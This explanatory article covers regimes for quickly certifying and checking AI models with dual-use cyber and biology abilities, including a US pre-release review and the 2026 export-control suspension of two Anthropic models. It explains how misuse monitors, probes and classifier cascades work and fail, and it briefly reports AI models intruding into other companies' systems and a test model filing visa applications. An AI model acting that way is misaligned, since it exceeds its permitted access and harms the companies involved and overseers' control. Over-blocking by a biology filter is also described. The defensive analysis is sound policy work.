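# Fast-Track Certification and Verification Regimes for AI-Enabled Dual-Use Threats

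## Dual-use AI threats and the problem of checking claims in time

Fast-track certification and verification regimes are arrangements for checking claims about artificial intelligence on short deadlines, sometimes within days or hours. Governments and companies have set them up for AI abilities that can both protect people and seriously harm them, especially finding software flaws and designing biological molecules. The claim may concern a new model, its filters, a person who wants access to it, or an attack already carried out with it. Quick checks usually rest on less evidence, but delays can keep a useful tool from defenders or leave an attacker free to continue.

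The problem became urgent with Claude Mythos. Anthropic withheld the model from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking skills, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. US Executive Order 14409 now sets apart models with advanced cyber capabilities.

### One ability, two uses

The phrase "dual use" comes from export control. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a think-tank brief from around 2024, defines a dual-use technology as one with both civilian and military applications, following the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement that 42 countries recognise. American rules on pathogen research use the phrase more broadly, for work that might affect public health, crops, the environment or national security. The broader sense fits AI better, because a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang are both civilians, and a distinction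 between civilian and military use would not separate them. In this sense, a dual-use capability is an ability of an AI model that can be used both for protection and for serious harm. The term has no settled legal meaning, and the EU AI Act does not use it for AI models.

A bank's programmers might ask a model to list the weaknesses in the bank's payment software that an outsider could exploit, so that they can repair them. If the software contains a freely available component, a thief can ask about that component, perhaps in the same words, and learn of the same weaknesses in it. In describing the filters on Claude Fable 5, a public model based on Mythos, Anthropic says it wants defenders to be able to scan their code this way, though the same scan could help prepare an attack. For riskier tasks, such as writing a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw), the company says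 that whether the work is legitimate depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", but the text of a request seldom provides reliable evidence of either.

Restricting AI's cyber capabilities for everyone and leaving them open both carry risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized by the legal blog Inside Privacy, warns that limits on harmful cyber uses can slow defensive innovation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that AI models uncovered critical vulnerabilities in foundational software in October 2026, and that a general rise in cyberattacks followed.

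Medical research sometimes requires working with toxins or pathogens. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they are targeting. A model that helps with such work has skills that a weapon-maker would also want, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that broadly suppressing these skills could impede medicine and defensive research.

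### Four claims and three kinds of check

A government or company that wants to manage such an ability may need to know what a model can do, for instance whether it can break into an unfamiliar system without help. It may also need to know whether the model's safeguards (measures against harmful use, including training, filters and monitoring) work. The usual threat to safeguards is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past them. Claims about who a user is need different evidence, because testing the model cannot show that a user works for the hospital whose network she wants to probe. The evidence for claims that misuse has happened is in logs and on victims' machines.

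In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that companies write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. The case would break the assertion that the model is safe into smaller claims, each with verifiable evidence. For example, one claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit flaws in a realistic setting. Any later event that weakens a claim would count as an incident, and the company would have to notify the government within 24 hours. This would make it possible to learn that a claim was wrong before a disaster happens.

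Three words describe the checking itself:

- Certification is a decision by an authorised body that a model, user or company meets a stated standard. It normally comes before release or before access.
- Verification means checking a specific claim against evidence that the claimant does not fully control. It happens on demand, whenever somebody has reason to doubt or rely on the claim.
- Detection means finding signs of misuse while people are using the model. It runs continuously.

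*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a 2024 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, uses a worked example to show where verification fits. A company finds during development that its model can exploit flaws in simulated computer systems, and reports this to a government coordinator, who passes the report to the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA then confirms that the model finds certain flaws in older systems, so that infrastructure operators don't have to rely on the company's word, and arranges for them to use the model for repairs.

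Certificates can become outdated. CFG complained that evaluations often stopped at release, although risky abilities can come to light afterwards. Detecting misuse has a tighter deadline. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a "harm window" that opens when an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one of the paper's transcripts, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 would be too late, while one at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong. The median window was ten messages long when a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking pieces, and two messages long when a hostile instruction reached the agent through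 one of its tools.

### What "fast-track" means: the emergency authorisation of medicines

Fast-track certification is certification granted on a short deadline, usually on less evidence and with the option to revoke the certificate later. In a well-documented example from medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues emergency use authorisations, which let people use a product before it has full approval.

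The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify emergency use. Under FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), the agency must then find that the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease, that the product "may be effective", that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that there is no adequate, approved and available alternative. FDA expressly requires less evidence for "may be effective" than for ordinary approval.

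The guidance refers to decisions "within hours or days", but only if the maker has already given the agency adequate information for review. Mezher (2020), in *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*, reported that the COVID-19 vaccine took three weeks from request to authorisation. The agency's usual goals are ten months for a standard review and six for a priority review, according to the television station 13News Now. By the time of authorisation, the vaccine's makers had run a trial with over 43,000 participants. A three-week deadline without such preparation would be a much weaker check.

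The lower standard is tolerable because an authorisation can be revoked. The FDA authorised chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 on 28 March 2020 and revoked the authorisation 79 days later, on 15 June, in a letter (FDA, 2020). Science News' *The FDA has canceled emergency use of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19* reported that the agency's chief scientist by then judged the drugs unlikely to work against the virus and that the legal criteria for authorisation were no longer met.

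An emergency use authorisation lasts until the agency revokes it or the health secretary ends the underlying declaration, as FDA's *FAQs* explain. The agency reviews each authorisation periodically, and after a year it must tell the maker in writing what stands in the way of full approval. Even so, the COVID-19 authorisations for drugs and biological products will end only on 29 June 2027, more than seven years after the emergency determination of February 2020, according to FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)*. Those for devices end on 26 December 2026, as Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026) noted.

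Anthropic made a similar trade-off with Fable 5, though no regulator set the terms. The company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for better safeguards would have delayed it by weeks or months. Its safety classifier, a smaller AI system that flags or blocks dangerous requests and answers, had a wide "safety margin", so it also caught many harmless questions and sent them to a less capable model. A reporter for Understanding AI triggered the switch by asking "What is protein?" In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the margin, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests.

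The comparison with medicine fails for AI models whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are public, because nobody can recall them. The FDA can stop further distribution of a drug and have the remaining stock disposed of. An AI company can similarly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Detection is also difficult because misuse is rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 10 of them malicious, and its filter flags 99% of malicious requests and 1% of benign ones. On average, the filter will catch nearly all 10 malicious requests but also flag about 10,000 benign ones, so only about one in 1,000 flagged requests will be malicious.

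In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of benign requests that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are real = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When misuse is very rare, the chance that a flag is real is about *p* × *r*/*f*, where *p* is the rate of misuse, *r* is the catch rate, and *f* is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases treated as dangerous). A perfect catch rate would barely help, because *r* is already close to 1. Cutting false positives to a tenth would make a flag about ten times as likely to be real. The rate of misuse matters just as much. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, assumes that 8 in every 100 queries are malicious, and at that rate about nine in ten of the same filter's flags would be real. Psychologists call it the base-rate fallacy when people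 judge a detector by its accuracy and forget how rare the event is.

Tests of detectors show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector that scores a random attack above a random harmless run about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of runs, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real. Precision (the share of alerts that are real) also depended on the kind of harmless traffic. At the 2% rate, it fell from 11.7% on plainly benign runs to 3.9% on harmless runs that are hard to tell from attacks. This is a problem for dual-use fields, where a professional's ordinary work can look like an attack.

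Filters can keep extra refusals below 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier Anthropic filter raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations. At that rate, a filter would still refuse about 3,800 more of every million harmless requests.

The standard remedy is to run a second check on whatever the first one flags. If each further check has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, the number of false alarms falls quickly. The last column assumes that a person then spends five minutes on each remaining flag.

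| Checks passed through | Malicious requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are real | Human review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 834 hours |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 1 in 11 | 9 hours |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 9 in 10 | under 1 hour |

With one filter and a million requests a day, the service would need over 100 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. An automatic second check reduces the work to slightly more than one reviewer's shift, and only the 1% of requests flagged by the first filter wait for it.

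The weak point of a second check is that its errors may not be independent of the first's. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example in which a second check raises the share of findings that are real from 14% to 57%, but cautions that two differently prompted copies of one model tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second check repeated every mistake of the first, all 10,000 false alarms in the example would remain. A second check also cannot recover a dangerous case that the first treated as harmless. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of screening web traffic, put a lightweight filter in front of a fast AI model and forwarded only the most suspicious fifth of requests. Detection of one unfamiliar type of attack fell from 99% to 19% with the simplest filter and to 79% with a better one.

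Running the fast model in that study on ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year. If 1% of benign traffic goes on to a slower check, that check becomes the bigger expense once each examination costs more than about $0.003, as any human review would.

Developers have tried to save time by starting with a check that takes very little computation. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) begins with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and uses a more compute-intensive combination of classifiers as its second stage. Alfano and colleagues trained a probe for cyber misuse that caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a separate model reading the text caught 72.7%. Both were set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of benign sessions. The probe slowed the main model's output by 0.6%. Probes make continuous checking practical,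 but a 5% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking ordinary traffic outright.

While a slower check runs, the operator has to hold the request or let it proceed. Holding it mostly delays harmless users, but if it proceeds, the check may finish too late to prevent harm. With a stolen database, the harm may be done within a few messages, which leaves no time for a human reviewer.

### Five questions for comparing regimes

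Regimes for models, users, software flaws and DNA orders look unlike one another, but the same questions apply to all of them.

1. Which claim does the regime check? Evidence for one claim can pass for evidence of another. A verified identity says little about what a person will do with a model.
2. Who checks it, and with what access? A tester who sees only the public version cannot tell whether a model lacks an ability or a filter is hiding it. Ortega would give government investigators extensive access to a model's answers and some to its internal workings.
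3. How fast does the answer come, and when does the clock start? The FDA's "hours or days" leave out the preparation.
4. What follows from a bad result? It may be a weaker model for one question, a closed account, or the withdrawal of a product from everyone.
5. Who bears the cost of errors? With Fable 5's biology filter, students and doctors bore the false positives. The cost of a false negative can fall on people who have never used the model.

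## The 30-day US government review before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary procedure for the US government to examine advanced AI models before their makers release them. Section 3 of the order describes the procedure in about a page, and the White House has not published the framework that fills in the details. Public evidence about how the review works comes mostly from the order, reporters' sources and the release of one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

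### The steps in Section 3

Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had to set up the procedure within 60 days. The procedure has five parts.

1. Benchmarking: the agencies develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
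2. Designation: the director of the NSA decides whether a model meets the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development.
3. Access: the developer lets the government use the model for up to 30 days. Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property are meant to protect the company's material during that time.
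4. Choice of partners: the developer and the government together select "trusted partners" that get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
5. No licence: nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model.

Under the order, the government gets its access in the days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", although news reports usually describe the window as 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and the later public release, which is when GPT-5.6 was delayed.

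The review also has a narrow scope. The benchmark measures a model's cyber capabilities and does not cover biology, and the order does not direct the agencies to test whether a model's safeguards hold. The only stated effect of a designation is to bring the model into the early-access scheme, and it leads to no particular restriction.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model and relies on existing budgets. Axios noted that the order also gives no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which has tested models since the Biden administration. The order lists CAISI's parent agency only among those to consult.

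### How 90 days became 30

Officials began planning the review after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without the power to block their release. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release.

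Trump was due to sign an order later in May but called it off at the last minute. The leaked draft, published in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, gave the government up to 90 days for its review. Section 3 of the draft is otherwise nearly identical to Section 3 of the final order. It already included the clause against mandatory licensing, so the change from May to June was a shorter review window. Some later accounts wrongly described it as a switch from compulsory to voluntary review.

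David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, reportedly took the industry's concerns to Trump the night before the signing. Sacks argued that companies were cooperating anyway, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might someday become mandatory. Trump gave a similar reason in public, saying "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". Another explanation was that the top chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Tech Jack Solutions, a website on technology compliance, relayed thinly sourced reports that the laboratories had asked for 14 days. The White House has not explained why it chose 30.

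The best-supported reason for shortening the review window is fear of delay. But the Congressional Research Service says one way the scheme could fail is if the review is too short to identify the risks. Shortening the window also didn't address Sacks's worry that voluntary review would turn into something else.

### GPT-5.6: a preview by request

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 at the time.

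*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes what followed and quotes the company's statements. On 26 June OpenAI released the model only to "a small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. It said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand and had limited the preview at their request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The model came out on 9 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

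The preview lasted 13 days, well under the 30 in the order. But the total length of the review is unknown, because OpenAI has not said when officials began their examination. The 13 days also came after the trusted partners had the model, a stage at which the order provides for no government review. All of this happened before 1 August, when the framework was due, so the agencies were improvising.

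Outsiders cannot tell what the wait achieved. Officials may have found a problem that OpenAI fixed, found nothing, or just needed the time. CAISI might once have published an assessment, but the administration told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The GPT-5.6 case is therefore decent evidence about the speed of the review process but not about its accuracy.

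### The framework of August 2026

The White House said it finished the framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and companies that were not invited learned nothing. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

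Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model (one whose weights the developer does not release) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, models stay in high-security environments with limited access and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge. Companies were told to submit models as close to public release as possible.

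The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and does not restrict them after release. The exclusion is odd if the aim is to catch dangerous capabilities in time. A check before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall their weights once they are published.

The exclusion is partly practical, because a voluntary scheme would not reach Moonshot, Alibaba and the other Chinese companies behind many of the best open models. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, called the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and said that limits on Chinese models were a separate fight. This does not explain why the framework also leaves out American open models of equal ability. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported a day later that the administration was considering including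 open models.

Without a public threshold, a developer cannot tell in advance whether the review will apply. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody has a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box". The uncertainty affects small companies most. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that firms outside the briefing would have to decide whether to opt in to rules they had not read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and the right asked in September for the framework to be published. Open-source developers had mostly missed the preview that large companies received.

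The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part in the scheme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### The Super Intelligence Force

The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September, and when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the remaining unknowns on 13 October. By then the White House had added two more arrangements.

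On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord. Its main commitments are internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves open whether these steps should later become law.

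On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force would consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027.

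At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, on biosecurity and dual-use applications, and on control of models. It discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. Such a system could cover some of what a pre-release review misses, but the task force has not said what will happen to the 30-day review.

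### The case for a short, secret and voluntary review

The design's most obvious advantage is speed. Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the government had an order, a test under development and a procedure for using it, while Congress was still discussing draft bills. A company that takes part waits weeks, whereas the maker of a new drug normally waits months for a regulator. The short wait also means that defenders who need the model to repair software lose little time.

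There is also a good argument for keeping at least the tests secret. A developer that knows the exact tasks can train its model to fail them while leaving the underlying ability in place. The NSA may also want to test models on software flaws that nobody has repaired yet, and publishing those tests would reveal the flaws to attackers.

A willing company can give the government help that would be hard to compel, such as providing early versions of a model, explaining odd results and letting its engineers assist with testing. The Congressional Research Service expects companies and agencies to work more closely on security, but warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems creates a target for thieves. The order gives no one the power to refuse a release, so the government does not have to defend that power in court.

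In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026), a consultant on AI governance, accepts that governments have reviewed dual-use technologies before release for decades and that some technical detail should stay classified. But De Mooy distinguishes the threshold that triggers a review from the methods used to test a technology. Export rules long set public thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software or the performance of a chip, while the government kept its assessment methods secret, so companies could tell whether the rules applied to them. The government could do the same for AI by publishing a list of capabilities that trigger a review.

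That reply seems right. The need to protect test questions justifies the classified benchmark the order provides for, but it is a poor reason to hide the length of a review, the possible outcomes or the rules for choosing partners.

### The case that it is licensing in practice

A licensing regime normally requires companies to get permission first, allows an authority to refuse it, and penalises companies that go ahead without it. The order includes none of these elements, but the Center for American Progress argues that the administration's conduct has introduced all three in practice.

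OpenAI changed its launch because officials asked, and launched broadly once they approved. Two weeks earlier, the government had shown what it could do to a company's product by imposing export controls on Anthropic. The Center doubts that any company could treat the next request as optional. It adds that a president could use such a system to favour friends, and gives the hypothetical example of granting one party's campaign early access to a model while denying it to the other. The Center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and it would accept Congress giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, with safeguards.

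Objections have also come from other political directions. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) criticised an evaluation process whose criteria and reasoning the public will never see. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by secret, voluntary rules. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) asked for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

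The licensing description fits the GPT-5.6 release well. Altman's complaint makes it unlikely that OpenAI would have chosen the limited preview on its own, and the broad launch came a day after the government's approval. But this is only one release, and it happened in the weeks before the framework existed. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, and nothing public suggests that officials delayed that model. No company is known to have refused a request under the scheme, so the consequences of refusing are unknown.

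Companies may also like the arrangement because they can tell customers they have been through the review. De Mooy thinks this incentive could keep the scheme going without compulsion. But unlike an applicant for an ordinary licence, a company that feels obliged to wait has no published standard to meet, no written decision and nobody to appeal to.

### When day 30 passes

Under the order, a developer may release a model after the government has had it for 30 days, even if government testers are still worried. Section 3 gives the agencies access to the model but no power to block its release, and the clause on licensing rules out interpreting the section to include one.

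The text does not really set a deadline for a decision. It counts the window back from the date the developer plans to release the model to partners, so if the plan slips by a week, the window does too. De Mooy notes that after GPT-5.6 nothing defined when the review period started, what could justify extending it, or what happened when it ran out. The unpublished framework may contain more detail, but a developer that has not seen it cannot rely on that.

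American merger law has a complete 30-day review period. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days.

| Question | Merger review | Model review under the order |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock? | A complete notification | Not stated; the window counts back from the planned release |
| What extends it? | A formal demand for more information | Not stated |
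| What if it runs out? | The companies may merge | The order gives no power to stop the release |
| How can officials still intervene? | They can ask a court to block the deal | They can ask the developer to wait, or use another law |

The last row matters most in practice. Officials who are unhappy on day 30 can request a delay, as they did with OpenAI, or use export controls, as they did with Anthropic. A developer then has to guess how serious they are. It also could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit, because under Section 5 the order creates no right enforceable against the government.

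De Mooy would set a maximum review period, with release as the default. To keep restricting a model, officials would have to cite a specific law and give their reasons. Every review would end in release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a time-limited delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named law. This would make the process more predictable but would also pressure testers to finish. Such a rule works only if 30 days is enough for a competent examination, and no public data show whether it is.

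### Models that never leave the company

The 30 days are counted back from the date a developer plans to release a model to others, so the window never opens if a company keeps its best model for its own staff. The order lets developers voluntarily ask for a designation during development, but the advice to submit models close to release makes an early look even less likely. There is a sensible reason for that advice, since officials learn little about the product customers will use from testing an unfinished version. But a company may then have worked with a model for months before the government sees it.

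A model can cause harm without being released to customers. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three intrusions by its own models into other companies' systems, and Meta reported one in August. All three laboratories' incidents happened during safety testing, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Stan reports that the Super Intelligence Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. All of these incidents arose from the developer's own use of a model, which a review of releases is not designed to examine.

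Staff can also misuse an internal model, and thieves can steal it. In remarks published by the Institute for Law & AI, its own Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate and "greater visibility into internal deployments". The review could also start when a model reaches a certain measured ability, whether or not anyone plans to sell it. Developers would then have to test models during training and report the results to the government, which a voluntary scheme cannot guarantee.

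De Mooy adds that companies increasingly combine several models with tools and data, and that the combination may be able to do things no single model can. A benchmark for one model would not detect those abilities, even if the company submitted every model it had.

### American and British testers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, also tests models before release. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government may now test models before UK AISI does.

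Whether the US has a right to test models before UK AISI depends on the meaning of "other trusted partners" in the order. If UK AISI is such a partner, it gets access after the US agencies, which may take up to 30 days. Otherwise, the order doesn't cover British access, and a developer could give both governments access at the same time. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. The British government did not answer Axios's questions, and the European Union declined to comment. In October, Conner still considered it an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. No public text settles who tests first, so a claim that the US has a right to do so rests on an interpretation of that phrase.

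The order of testing affects how much testing gets done. If two governments each need three weeks, testing in turn takes six weeks instead of the three it would take if they tested at the same time. A company in a hurry would be tempted to cut the later test short. That would also hurt the United States, because a second team with different methods can find what the first one missed.

### What the law allows

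A president can direct federal agencies, but cannot use an executive order to impose new duties on companies unless Congress has granted that power. Congress has passed no law requiring approval for AI models in general, so officials would have to rely on older statutes, such as export-control law or the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

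Courts might not accept an old statute as the basis for a permanent approval system. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic and political significance. Control over the release of every frontier model would very probably be such a matter. A temporary order against one model is easier to defend.

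A new statute would solve that problem but would still have to comply with the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means banning speech before it is published. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government invoked national security.

Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein's encryption code was expression, and that requiring an export licence to publish it was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision came. By the panel's reasoning, a researcher's published algorithm is probably protected. Model weights are a harder case because they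 are billions of numbers that a computer produced and no person reads. What people write with a model's help is probably their own protected speech, but the model itself has no right to speak. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, considers these the most important legal questions in AI and expects the courts to decide them.

First Amendment protection would not rule out every kind of review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to act quickly, bear the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a judge. An approval system for models with a firm deadline, written reasons and a fast appeal would have a fair chance of meeting those conditions. De Mooy's proposals would therefore help developers and also help the government defend the system in court.

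A scheme that the government calls voluntary can still be challenged in court. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had "advised" distributors that certain books were objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated the advice as censorship. A developer that delayed a model at the government's request could try the same argument, but it would have to show that the request was backed by a threat and persuade the judges that releasing a model is speech.

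The Congressional Research Service says Congress could keep the voluntary approach or require testing of certain models before release. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and the possibility of a congressional override.

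## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic had changed its filters and made several commitments. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

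### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
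| 12 June, about 9:59 pm | Fable 5 stops answering |
| 26 June | The department lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Most of these dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and outside records support the main ones. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the script got its first error at 9:59 pm. Anthropic had taken a little over four and a half hours to comply.

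The letter took effect at once and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It did not ask for a complete shutdown, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a Canadian working in Ohio. Many people also reach a model through their employer's software, so Anthropic would have had to know who was using each corporate account.

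The 26 June letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), said that talks with Anthropic had produced "significant progress". It dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for the organisations named in an annex and their foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but Anthropic had always protected it by choosing who could use it, and officials could review a list of names faster than they could judge a filter meant to withstand the whole public.

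Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out terms when he withdrew the controls. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

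### A licence requirement by letter

The Commerce Department normally controls exports through published rules that apply to every company. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reports that Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" until further notice or face civil and criminal penalties.

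An "is informed" letter can be issued quickly because it does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

The letter applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If an American chip company shows controlled blueprints to an engineer from India at its Texas office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that, under this rule, an AI export can occur while both the model and the user are in the United States.

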